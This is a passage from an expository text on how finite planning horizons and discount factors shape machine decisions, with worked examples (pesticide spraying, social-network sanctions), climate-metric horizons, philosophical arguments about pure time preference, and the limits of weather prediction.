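A planner that counts two steps sanctions the connector along with the extremists, while one that counts ten steps or has no limit leaves the connector alone. Kanwal and colleagues measure the effect of the short horizon as regret, the full value of the best choice minus the full value of the planner's choice. Here regret is 0.322, which makes the total loss about 50% larger than necessary, though the harsher sanction is still better than none.

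A planner with a short horizon picks the harsher sanction because its benefits come at once. The sanction lowers the connector's score from 0.6 to 0.2 and largely stops polarisation from passing to the moderates. Before discounting, the loss in the first step is 0.025 with the harsher sanction and 0.105 with the milder one, and in the second step it is 0.070 and 0.213. From the third step on, the harsher sanction does worse at every step, but its running total doesn't become the larger of the two until the seventh, so a planner that counted six steps would still choose it.

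Kanwal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the connector's resentment, which spreads through its many links until it affects the whole network. Another cause in the equations acts sooner. An unsanctioned connector drifts towards the moderates and pulls the extremists along, because it has five-sixths of the weight in the average that each extremist moves towards, compared with a third after a sanction. At the seventh step the extremists stand at 0.57 under the harsher sanction and 0.31 under the milder one. The moderates are still less polarised under the harsher sanction, at 0.04 against 0.12, so a moderator who watched only the moderates would think the harsher sanction was working.

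As in the pesticide case, the cut-off reverses the decision even though every prediction is correct. The example shows little about the distant future, because even the calculation with no cut-off barely counts it. With γ at 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 percent of the weight. The result also depends on γ. Below about 0.78, the harsher sanction would be the better choice even with no cut-off, and without discounting the milder one would be better by a wider margin. Kanwal and colleagues picked the rates at which resentment fades and spreads to illustrate the reversal, so the numbers are not evidence about how people on real platforms react to sanctions.

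### Looking wide or looking far

A planner with limited computing power also has to decide how many parties to represent. Kanwal and colleagues call this breadth, and measure it by adding up the parties and the links between them. They call the number of steps depth. Simulating one step takes work in proportion to breadth, so they assume that the total cost is

cost = c₁b + c₂bH^p

where b is the breadth, H is the depth, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and p is 1 or more. With a fixed budget, a larger b leaves room for a smaller H. If storing the parties costs almost nothing and p is 1, doubling the breadth halves the depth. If p is 2, it cuts the depth by about 30 percent.

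The five accounts and their six links give a breadth of 11. Suppose the budget is 66 units, with c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 and p = 1. A planner that represents every account can look six steps ahead, one too few, so it picks the harsher sanction. If it treats the two extremists as one party and the two moderates as another, it has only three parties and two links to represent, so it can look 13 steps ahead and makes the right choice. Merging the accounts loses no accuracy, because those merged start out the same and behave the same way.

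Merging further makes the planner's decisions worse. With the extremists and the connector in one group and the moderates in another, the planner can look 22 steps ahead. But under the model it must treat everyone in a group the same, so it can no longer sanction the extremists and spare the connector. Its regret is again 0.322, however far ahead it looks.

The exact trade-off depends on the formula assumed for the amount of computation. Kanwal and colleagues chose it for simplicity and set aside the worst case, in which the number of plans to compare grows exponentially with depth. In that case, adding breadth would reduce depth by less. If a program chooses between two options at each step and has to try every sequence, each extra step doubles the work, so doubling its breadth would reduce its depth by only about one step.

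Kanwal and colleagues use the same two dimensions to sketch moral theories, in what they call caricatures, as ways of using a limited budget. An act utilitarian considers many parties and looks a moderate distance ahead. A contractualist, who asks whether anyone affected could reasonably object to an action, considers few parties but follows the consequences for each a long way. A virtue ethicist relies on trained dispositions and does not simulate consequences at all. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree because one considers more parties and the other looks further ahead. The description is a better fit for how people with limited time might apply the theories than for the theories themselves, since act utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness counts every consequence.

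### When a short look-ahead loses nothing

A cut-off does no harm if the consequences it leaves out add the same amount to every option's score, because the ranking stays the same. For example, if a field of sandy soil drains in five days and overwatering does the crop no lasting damage, the field will be in the same condition on day six whatever the irrigation controller does today. Only the amount of water left in the tank will differ, so a five-day window is enough if the score includes a penalty for water used. In the pesticide decision, by contrast, the options' consequences keep differing for thirty years.

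In 2016, Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the damage when the planner's model is accurate. (When the model comes from limited data, a shorter horizon can even do better, as Jiang and colleagues had found the year before.) Some of these features concern the rewards, some concern how one state leads to another, and some concern the two together. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of the bounds:

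loss ≤ κ × (δ/2) × (γ_B − γ) / [(1 − γ_B) × (1 − γ_B(1 − δ/2))]

Here γ is the planning discount factor, and γ_B is the Blackwell threshold, above which the best policy no longer changes. The number κ (kappa) is the largest difference in value between two states when the agent acts optimally. The number δ (delta) measures how much the choice of action can change the probability of reaching each next state. It runs from 0, where the choice has no effect, to 2, where two actions never lead to the same next state.

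If δ is 0, the loss is 0, so the agent can safely choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system in which today's suggestion doesn't affect how users respond to later ones. This no longer holds if the suggestions gradually change the user, which Denton and colleagues fear chatbots do.

A small κ means that no situation is much worse than any other, as long as the agent acts well from then on. κ is small when mistakes are easy to undo. A delivery cart that takes a wrong turn can go back, so its worst position is only a few minutes worse than its best. A pupil who has dropped mathematics cannot easily go back, so the situations before and after differ by much more. With γ_B at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 9κ when δ is 2, so halving κ halves the bound. Reducing the agent's influence helps much less. Even if an action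 can shift the chances by only one percentage point (δ = 0.02), the bound is still about 4.5κ, because the agent may repeat the same small mistake at every step.

Situations can also become alike without anyone repairing anything. Mixing time measures how many steps it takes for a system's state to become almost independent of where it started. *MINT* (2026) cites an earlier result on estimating the value of a policy from data. Under certain conditions, the smaller of the effective horizon and a measure of mixing time determines how many steps of real experience the method needs before it relies on an estimate of the rest. If a system's starting state has almost no effect after 20 steps, the method does not need 1,000 steps of experience, even with an effective horizon of 1,000. *MINT* adds that mixing time can be hard to estimate from records of a system's behaviour. The records also have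 to describe everything that matters. Soil moisture readings alone would suggest that the field's past has no effect after a week, even with the pesticide still moving towards the wells.

Many of the tasks researchers use to test planners do seem forgiving. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) tested a simple rule on a set of standard environments. The rule picks the action that would give the highest average return if every later action were random. It came close to solving more than half of the environments. The rule counts late rewards, so it is not short-sighted like the four-year pesticide search, but it does not plan later actions. Its success means that in these tasks a good first move usually stays good even when random ones follow it.

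Jiang, Singh and Tewari tested their bounds on randomly generated problems, and Lefebvre and Durand used the same type. Lefebvre and Durand's problems have ten states and two actions, and each action can lead to three randomly chosen states. In such problems, the effects of one choice seldom last long, so a short horizon does little harm. The effects of a debt, a closed career path or a contaminated well last much longer, so a designer who relies on success in these tests would need separate evidence that the effects of choices fade as quickly in the new problem.

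## Whether a finite horizon amounts to a moral discount rate

A horizon of H years works as a discount schedule with a rate of zero for H years and an infinite rate afterwards. Many philosophers think it is wrong to give people's welfare less weight because it comes later, and a horizon seems to do the same thing more abruptly.

### Converting a horizon into a rate

The implicit discount rate of a cut-off is the rate that would lead to the same choice. One way to find it is to look for the rate that gives the same total. Suppose an action does 1 unit of harm every year forever, starting next year. A program with a horizon of H years counts H units. At a discount rate r, the total is

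1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³ + … = 1/r

The two totals are equal when r = 1/H. A 100-year horizon is then equivalent to a discount rate of 1 percent a year, and a 20-year horizon to 5 percent.

The pesticide harm starts in year 5 and stops after year 30, so it converts differently. With a horizon of 14 years, spraying and doing nothing tie. With discounting, they tie at about 6.2 percent a year, while the 1/H rule would give 7.1 percent. Other patterns of harm move the answer much further:

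| Harm | Rate that matches a 20-year horizon | Rate that matches a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year forever | 5% | 1% |
| Starts at 1 unit a year and grows 2% a year forever | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Starts at 1 unit a year and halves every 10 years | 2.2% | less than 0.01% |
| Pesticide (1 unit a year, years 5 to 30) | 3.0% | 0% |
| A single harm in year 30 | no finite rate | 0% |

The discount rate that matches a 20-year horizon therefore depends on the consequences of each decision, and a designer cannot work it out without knowing them. No finite rate matches the horizon in the last row, because any finite rate gives the harm some weight and the horizon gives it none.

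A horizon and a discount rate with matching totals also differ in who bears the loss. With a 100-year horizon, harm in year 99 counts in full and harm in year 101 doesn't count, while at a discount rate of 1 percent a year each counts at about 37 percent. People living in the next few decades therefore do better under the horizon, while those living after year 100 do worse.

### The horizon in greenhouse-gas accounting

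Governments already use a finite horizon to compare greenhouse gases. A gas's global warming potential is the heat that a one-off emission traps over a fixed number of years, divided by the figure for the same mass of carbon dioxide. Methane traps a lot of heat but has a lifetime of about 12 years, while part of any carbon dioxide emission stays in the air for centuries. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and about 84 tonnes over 20 years.

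The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, first presented horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years in 1990 as "candidates for discussion". The 100-year horizon later became the standard under the Kyoto Protocol. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC wrote that no scientific argument favours 100 years over other choices. It called the choice a value judgement because it depends on the weight given to effects at different times. Tol (2012) shows, though, that the warming potential is formally a special case of a measure of economic damage, with a finite horizon and a discount rate of zero.

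Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, calculated which discount rate each time horizon corresponds to. They added a one-off emission of either methane or carbon dioxide to standard projections and calculated the extra warming in each year. They assumed that damage grows with the square of the temperature rise and with the size of the world economy. They then discounted the damage at rates from 0.5 to 15 percent and compared the ratio of methane damage to carbon dioxide damage with methane's global warming potential at each horizon.

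The 100-year horizon matched a rate of 3.3 percent, and the middle half of the results from 972 combinations of assumptions ran from 2.7 to 4.1 percent. The 20-year horizon matched 12.6 percent (11.1 to 14.6), which was higher than the rate in any climate analysis published up to then. A 3 percent rate matched a horizon of 118 years, and a 7 percent rate matched 38 years.

These rates are two to three times what the 1/H rule gives, mainly because the damage grows with the economy. When Sarofim and Giordano held the economy constant, the rate for 100 years fell to 1.2 percent. Their own calculation also has a horizon, the year 2500. Stopping it after 150 years left the 3.3 percent rate unchanged, but stopping it after 100 years lowered the rate to 2.6 percent.

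Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, used a different method and found that a 100-year horizon corresponds to a discount rate of about 3 percent. For a 20-year horizon they give 7 percent "or greater", so that rate is much less certain.

The horizon that best matches a discount rate also depends on the gas. Sarofim and Giordano found that, at a 3 percent discount rate, the best horizon was 120 years for methane and more than 400 for PFC-14, a gas that lasts 50,000 years. For nitrous oxide, no horizon gave a ratio as high as the damage ratio. Using one horizon for all gases therefore corresponds to using a different discount rate for each.

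People may also choose a horizon for reasons unrelated to discounting. Sarofim and Giordano describe researchers and campaign groups who promote the 20-year horizon to draw attention to methane, and an argument for urgency based on avoiding climate tipping points. Tipping points matter largely because of their long-lasting consequences. Someone who chooses 20 years for that reason is concerned about the far future but acts as if discounting it at 12.6 percent.

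### What the rate contains

Economists usually split a discount rate for money or goods into two parts, using a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra 100 euros does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. The term ηg therefore discounts later goods because later people will probably be richer, not because of the date itself.

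Most of the 3.3 percent in the warming-potential calculation could come from this term. Sarofim and Giordano cite an estimate of 2.1 percent a year for growth per person. With η at 1, that leaves a δ of 1.2 percent, and with η at 1.5 it leaves about 0.15 percent. For the 20-year horizon, δ would be about 10 percent, and η would have to be 6 to bring it to zero.

The growth term doesn't apply to the pesticide case, because its units already measure welfare. An illness that lowers a villager's welfare by 1 unit counts as a loss of 1 unit however rich the village has become. The 6.2 percent discount rate that matches a 14-year horizon would therefore be entirely pure time preference.

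Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, review the two main ways of setting a social discount rate, from market prices and from ethical argument. A designer who sets a horizon based on a computer's speed implicitly sets a discount rate without using either method.

### The case against pure time preference

The objection rests on the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. Card and Smith take it from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who, in *The Methods of Ethics*, applied it to people living at different times. He allowed one exception, because our effects on later people are less certain.

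Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. In an earlier talk to a private society in Cambridge, he had seemed to accept discounting the future. One explanation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), is that the talk was about a personal rate and the paper about a public one. A person may care less about their own old age without having the right to apply the same rate to other people.

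In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit examined common reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty, economic growth and the return on investment. They argued that some of these are good reasons, but that time itself is not a reason to discount. They compared distance in time to distance in space, since nobody thinks an injury matters 5 percent less for every thousand kilometres between the victim and the person who caused it. In their view, analysts should count each real reason separately, because none of them necessarily grows at a steady rate.

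Small discount rates have large effects over long periods. John Broome, another philosopher, objects that discounting would have required people living before Julius Caesar to judge the World Wars less bad than Caesar's wars. At 1 percent a year, one death in Caesar's wars would have counted as much as about 300 million deaths in the twentieth century, which is more than the two World Wars caused together. Under a 100-year horizon, which gives a constant stream the same total value as a 1 percent rate, the World Wars would have counted for nothing.

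Economists who accept the principle often keep a small positive δ for the chance that humanity dies out. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, set δ at 0.1 percent a year, which implies a roughly 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100. At that rate, harm to the village wells in year 30 keeps 97 percent of its weight. To reach 6.2 percent a year through risk alone, the designer would have to believe there was only about a one in six chance that anyone would still be drinking the water in year 30.

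In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) works out which risks can justify a rate of this kind. An event qualifies if the model leaves it out and the options are equally good from the event onwards. Extinction qualifies for climate policy because no policy makes a difference to a species that no longer exists. A plague doesn't qualify, because its harm depends on how many people are alive, and earlier policy affects that number. Mintz-Woo adds to Stern's figure the small probabilities that people leave Earth or live sealed off from its climate, which raises δ to 0.12 percent.

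Under Mintz-Woo's conditions, a horizon is justified as a risk adjustment only if a qualifying event is certain to happen at year H and cannot happen before. For example, if a reservoir will flood the field and the village in year 14, and everybody will move to a town with its own water supply, a 14-year horizon for the well water is right. Without a known date, a risk produces weights that fall gradually, never a sharp cut-off.

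Parfit also objected even to discounting for risk, because it misdescribes the moral view behind the calculation by making distant harms look less important when they are only less likely. Broome prefers to list the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Mintz-Woo replies that a modeller who does so has to put a value on human extinction, while a discount rate avoids the question. This reply is fair for a climate model with a published δ. Parfit's objection is stronger for a machine with a horizon hidden in its settings, because a reader can see that the later years are missing but not why.

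### Defences of pure time preference

One defence starts from futures without end. Compare a future in which every second generation has a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0 with a future that is the same except that the second generation also has 1:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The lower future is better for one generation and worse for none, so it ought to rank higher. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so one is a rearrangement of the other. If the order of generations doesn't matter at all, they should rank equally.

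The economist Peter Diamond proved a sharper version in 1965 that needs only swaps between two generations. No complete ranking of endless futures can meet three conditions at once:

- A future that is better for some generation and worse for none ranks higher.
- Swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference.
- Very small changes to every generation's welfare do not reverse a ranking.

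Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that a person must favour earlier welfare if their ranking meets a few conditions of this kind and also stays the same from one period to the next.

These proofs don't support any particular rate, since a δ of a billionth of a percent would make the sums finite. Nor do they apply to the pesticide decision, whose effects end in year 30. Ramsey also avoided the problem without discounting. He assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and had the community minimise its total shortfall from Bliss over time. That total stays finite if the community approaches Bliss quickly enough.

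A finite horizon would also make the sum finite, but it raises the question of how much to leave at the end. Ramsey faced this question in his treatment of a person with a fixed lifespan. Such a person saves less than a community that lives forever, and over a long enough life first saves and then spends the savings. How much is left at the end depends on what the person decides to leave to heirs, and Ramsey had to assume that amount. A planner with a finite horizon and no terminal value leaves nothing to heirs, unless leaving something would not lower the sum it maximizes.

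Another defence of a positive δ is that a δ of zero demands too much of people alive now. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. Under his rule, savings multiplied by the value of an extra pound spent should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. Ramsey put Bliss at 8 units and the enjoyment from spending £200 at 3, a gap of 5. An extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit at that level of spending, and 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this much saving was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

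The economist Kenneth Arrow described a case in which only one generation can invest. For each unit it gives up, every later generation gets a tiny gain, forever. Without discounting, the gains add up to more than any sacrifice, so that generation would have to give up almost everything. Arrow thought no morality could reasonably require this.

Parfit answered that a limit on sacrifice should be stated directly. If people today need not ruin themselves for posterity, that holds whether posterity lives next year or in a thousand years, so a discount rate expresses the limit badly. A small rate can also still demand large sacrifices. At Mintz-Woo's 0.12 percent, a permanent gain of 1 unit a year is worth more than 800 units today. The argument from sacrifice also concerns failing to provide benefits, whereas the pesticide decision concerns causing harm. The farmer would lose 10 units by not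 spraying, which is a real loss but hardly ruin.

Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* defends a positive rate on different grounds. It suggests that philosophers agree on zero because they have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on one's own relation to the people affected. Just as a parent has reason to favour their own child, a generation might have reason to favour its near descendants. Mogensen takes up Parfit's objection that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms. The objection seems strong in the pesticide case, because a parent may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's but may not poison the stranger's well to benefit their own child. Applying the argument to a machine such as an irrigation controller, which has no descendants, would also require its designer to say whose partiality it represents.

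The philosopher Joseph Heath has also defended pure time preference against the standard objections. Tarsney (2017) examines that defence in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* and concludes that, at least for climate policy, a discount rate represents the underlying concerns so poorly that analysts should drop it and find better methods. The same advice applies to a horizon, which is cruder than a constant rate.

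### Telling a shortcut from a preference

Designers usually limit a machine's horizon because a longer search would take too long, not for any of the reasons given in these defences. They can do this without any view about the value of later welfare. Yet the villagers who drink the water in year 30 get the same result whether the program stopped early because its computer was slow or because its owner didn't care about them. The two cases differ when circumstances change, because a horizon set to save time should be extended once a longer search is practical.

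One way to check whether a finite horizon comes from the goal or from a practical limit is to supply more computing power. This should lengthen a four-year search limited by its computer, as in the first pesticide example, but not one whose goal covers only four years. Similarly, if the designer lowered γ only to make learning stable, a better learning method should let the designer raise it again.

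The other check is to supply reliable news of a harm beyond the horizon. A plain four-year search has no input for such news, so the check has to include the people who maintain the search. They can add a terminal value of −26 to the sprayed field, which takes one subtraction and no further search. If they understand the news, can act on it with little effort and still leave it out, the amount of computation required no longer explains the cut-off.

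The two checks give different results for different reasons:

| Reason for the short horizon | More computing power | Reliable news of a later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Searching further costs too much | Horizon gets longer | The harm counts |
| Forecasts become unreliable | No change | The harm counts |
| Later welfare matters less | No change | The harm counts for less or not at all |
| The designer limits the machine's remit, for instance for safety | No change | The machine leaves it out, and its operators have to deal with it |

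The last two rows look alike from outside, so a machine's failing both checks doesn't necessarily reflect a preference about time. To separate the two cases, one can ask the designer about two harms that are equally certain, equally large and equally within the machine's remit, and that differ only in date. A designer who gives the later harm less weight has a pure time preference by definition. Asking about late benefits also helps. A designer who extends the window to include the clinic that opens in year 20, but not the wells, is discounting the people who drink from the wells rather than the future.

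Some of the ethical machines described earlier give unclear results. Winfield's robots looked 10 seconds ahead because of simulation time, but the team could have looked further by comparing fewer moves, so the horizon was partly a choice about how to use the computer. How the team used a computer twice as fast would show whether they wanted to compare more moves or look further ahead. The planner that decides whether Hal should steal insulin stops when the delivery arrives, and faster hardware wouldn't change that. Its designers would have to decide whether next month's trial belongs in the problem.

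Card and Smith compare fairness rules for lending to a discount factor of 0, but allow that the people who wrote the rules may have intended good long-run results. In that case the rules are a shortcut to those results, and evidence that equal approval rates leave some borrowers in lasting debt should lead the writers to change them. But nothing in the rules would prompt anyone to look for that evidence.

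### When the designer knows who is left out

Suppose a hydrologist tells the designer that the pesticide will reach the wells in year five, and the designer then sets the horizon at four years. The calculation is the same as before, but leaving out the harm is no longer an oversight.

The people left out include many who are already alive. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), points out that generations overlap, so a policy that discounts later welfare also disfavours today's young people. With a pure rate of 3 percent and 25 years between generations, each generation gets about 48 percent of the weight of its parents' generation. A finite horizon also favours older people. If everybody lives to 85, a 20-year horizon covers the whole remaining life of a 70-year-old but only a quarter of a five-year-old's.

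Many moral traditions distinguish foreseeing a harm from intending it, and this distinction may make the designer less blameworthy than somebody who wanted the villagers to fall ill. But it usually excuses a foreseen harm only when avoiding the harm would require a great sacrifice, and the designer could have avoided this one by entering one number.

Another reply is that every horizon leaves somebody out. This is true, and it excuses the designer for effects that nobody could have identified in advance, especially if unknown effects tend to cancel out, which is a question about prediction. It does not excuse the designer for leaving out the illness in the village, because the hydrologist has specified its place, date and size.

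Designers can also argue that preventing the later harm is someone else's job. If a regulator bans the chemical, for example, the controller doesn't need to model wells. Engineers often divide work this way, and the argument is reasonable when the regulator exists and has the hydrologist's report. If only the designer has read the report, preventing the harm is still the designer's job.

Parfit's own work suggests a reply. Large policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, so the people harmed decades later might never have existed under another policy, and it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that Ramsey's theory avoids this problem by taking the future population as given. The reply is weak for one farmer's field, which will hardly change who lives in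 the village. It also doesn't help a consequentialist, who adds up the welfare of whoever exists and would count 26 years of illness in either case.

On the subjective reading of consequentialism, the right act is whichever one the agent has reason to believe is best. Card and Smith object that this seems to excuse people who happen to have a poor model of the world. A designer who sets a short horizon gives the machine a poor model on purpose. Even if the program chooses correctly given that model, the model's gaps don't excuse the designer, who knew about the wells when setting the horizon.

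Sarofim and Giordano mention a suggestion by climate researchers to publish the 20-year and 100-year warming potentials side by side, so that readers can see how much a conclusion depends on the horizon. A designer could do the same with the pesticide program by reporting the score for spraying at both four years (+10) and thirty years (−16). Whoever approves the spraying would then have to choose knowingly between the two figures.

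## Limits of prediction as a reason for choosing a horizon

Both scores for spraying, +10 at four years and −16 at thirty, are calculated as if the forecast were certain. Real forecasts usually get worse with distance, so a common proposal is that a machine should look ahead only as far as it can predict. This rule does not imply that later welfare matters less, so it avoids the objections to pure time preference. But it assumes that a planner should ignore consequences it cannot predict well.

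### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

In 2015, Jiang and colleagues proved a precise version of the idea. Their planner does not know the true probabilities of moving from one state to another. It tries each action n times in each state, counts the results, and computes the policy that would be best if these estimates were exact. If the evaluation discount factor is γ_eval and the planner uses a lower factor γ, its planning loss is, with high probability, at most

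(γ_eval − γ) Rmax / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2 Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √( ln(2SAΠ/q) / 2n )

Rmax is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and q is the chance that the guarantee fails. Π is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from relying on a faulty model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the planner collects more data. With γ at 0, the planner takes the highest immediate reward in every state, and wrong probabilities cannot change that choice, so Π, the number of candidate policies, is 1. As γ rises, more policies become candidates, and it becomes more likely that one of them looks best only because of accidents in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting.

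Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated Π for random problems with ten states and two actions, and found that it rises gradually to about 20. With their estimate, rewards between 0 and 1, γ_eval at 0.99, a 1 percent chance of failure and 200,000 observations of each action in each state, the formula gives these limits:

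| Planning γ | Cost of short-sightedness | Cost of model error | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 27 | **77** |
| 0.99 | 0 | 106 | 106 |

The loss can never exceed 100 here, so the last row gives no guarantee. The formula covers the worst case and is much too cautious for setting γ in practice. According to Arumugam and colleagues, it yields the full 0.99 only with more than about 900,000 observations.

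Jiang and colleagues also measured the loss directly on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. They gave the planner 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions each, so the largest data set averaged only 25 observations of each action in each state. They evaluated the resulting plans at γ = 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.40 and 0.65. The effective horizon is about 3 steps at 0.65, compared with 100 at 0.99. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

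A designer can estimate the best γ by planning with different values on one part of the data and scoring each plan on the rest. Jiang and colleagues found that this method performed close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. The estimate is biased, though, because a small test sample can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

The figure of 3 steps does not carry over to problems where a choice has longer-lasting effects than in random problems. With γ at 0.65, the pesticide program would give 26 years of illness a total weight of 0.33, so it would spray no matter how good its data were. The theorem also applies only to the planning horizon, so a designer who lowers γ for this reason should raise it again as the model improves.

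The shorter horizon helps partly because the planner treats its estimates as exact. A planner that averaged over all the models its data allow, weighted by their plausibility, would by its own estimate do best with γ at 0.99, but that calculation is rarely practical. Arumugam and colleagues tried an alternative that takes less computation. They left γ at 0.99 and had the planner assume that it would take a random action some fraction of the time, which removes the advantage of plans that work only if every step goes as predicted. A moderate fraction worked best, and raising the fraction affected performance in almost the same way as lowering γ. Shortening the horizon is therefore only one way to make a planner more cautious when its model is unreliable.

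### Horizons that vary with the situation

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into its model, so errors build up. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if each prediction adds an error of at most ε and the model multiplies existing errors by at most L per step, the error after H steps grows roughly like εL^H/(L − 1) when L is above 1. With L at 1.2, the total error can reach 26ε after ten steps and 187ε after twenty. With L at 0.8, it never exceeds 5ε, however many steps the planner simulates. The fast-draining sandy field has an L below 1, so an irrigation controller could simulate it for months without large errors.

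The planner makes prediction errors more harmful by searching for the plan with the highest predicted score, which may score highly only because the model is wrong about it. *World Models* (2026) describes a method that trains several models on the same data and simulates only as far as their predictions are reliable, a limit it calls a "trust horizon". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists other remedies, including planners that regularly return to observed evidence.

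*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the horizon differ from state to state. Its example is a four-room maze with a model that is perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. A method with the same horizon everywhere failed to learn. The paper's method used a long horizon in the accurate rooms and a short one in the fourth, and it also outperformed a method that used no model.

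The program records the error in each of the model's predictions and adds up the expected errors over the steps ahead, as it would add up rewards. It computes an estimate for every horizon and averages them, giving less weight to horizons with larger expected errors. If the expected errors for three horizons were 0, 0.5 and 2, the weights could be 57, 35 and 8 percent. Xiao and colleagues chose gradual weights because they had no principled way to set an error threshold. Each estimate ends in a terminal value, so later rewards still count even where the model is poor.

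Horizons can also lengthen with experience. In Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues' *POMRL* (2022), an agent faces a series of related tasks, with only a few observations in each. It starts its model of each new task from the average of its earlier models. The average loss falls as the agent completes more tasks, and falls faster when the tasks are more alike, so the agent can plan further ahead in later tasks without more data from each.

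### Weather and the two-week limit

Scientists have studied the limits of prediction most closely in weather forecasting. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere eventually become as different as two states picked at random. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he argued that some fluids follow exact laws but look to any observer as though they did not.

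*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) describes how forecast errors grow. Errors in small-scale motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they produce errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind over larger areas, and these errors double every three days. At that rate, one degree becomes eight degrees in nine days, though the growth slows as the forecast approaches a random guess. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather cannot be predicted more than "a few weeks" ahead.

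Better measurements extend a forecast only a little, because halving the initial error gains only the time the error takes to double. Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that forecasts for the middle latitudes were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. They found that cutting the uncertainty in the starting data to a tenth added at most 5 days. If errors always doubled every three days, the gain would have been about 10 days, but the smallest errors grow faster than that.

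AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took GraphCast, a model trained on past weather, and searched for the starting conditions that would have made its forecasts match what then happened. They did this for two starting times on every day of 2020. The adjusted conditions cut the error at ten days by 86 percent, and in a smaller set of runs with a longer search, forecasts of pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days. They conclude that the atmosphere is predictable for much longer than two weeks.

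The search for these starting conditions used the actual outcome, so the results were not forecasts, and nobody yet knows how to find such conditions in advance. Some of the adjustments also compensated for errors in GraphCast itself. At four days, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent, but when Vonich and Hakim applied them to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, they reduced its error by only 21 percent.

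Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a reason to doubt that AI weather models can reveal how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Tiny errors grew more slowly in the AI models they tested than in physical simulations, which they trace to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that steps forward 1 hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, though its errors grew more like those in physical simulations. Leaving out detail makes the models better at forecasting large weather patterns, since they learn the average effect of small motions without having to predict each one. How far ahead a planner can usefully predict therefore depends partly on how much detail it predicts.

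### Averages last longer than daily forecasts

Lorenz did not think the limit on daily weather applied to climate. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Lorenz also pointed out that one can make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age will not have begun.

Predictability does not always fall steadily with distance into the future. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls the period from two to six weeks ahead a "predictability desert". By then, today's weather is a poor guide, but slow influences such as sea temperature do not yet provide a dominant, reliable signal. Further ahead, forecasters can still estimate how likely a season is to be unusually warm or wet. A planner that stopped at the two-week limit could not use these seasonal forecasts.

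In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years, or 2,920 steps of six hours. One model began to produce runaway values after about eight days. Pangu-Weather stayed stable but drifted into a state without seasons. Aurora and SFNO kept a realistic cycle of seasons almost throughout, although no model can predict whether it will rain on a given day in the second year.

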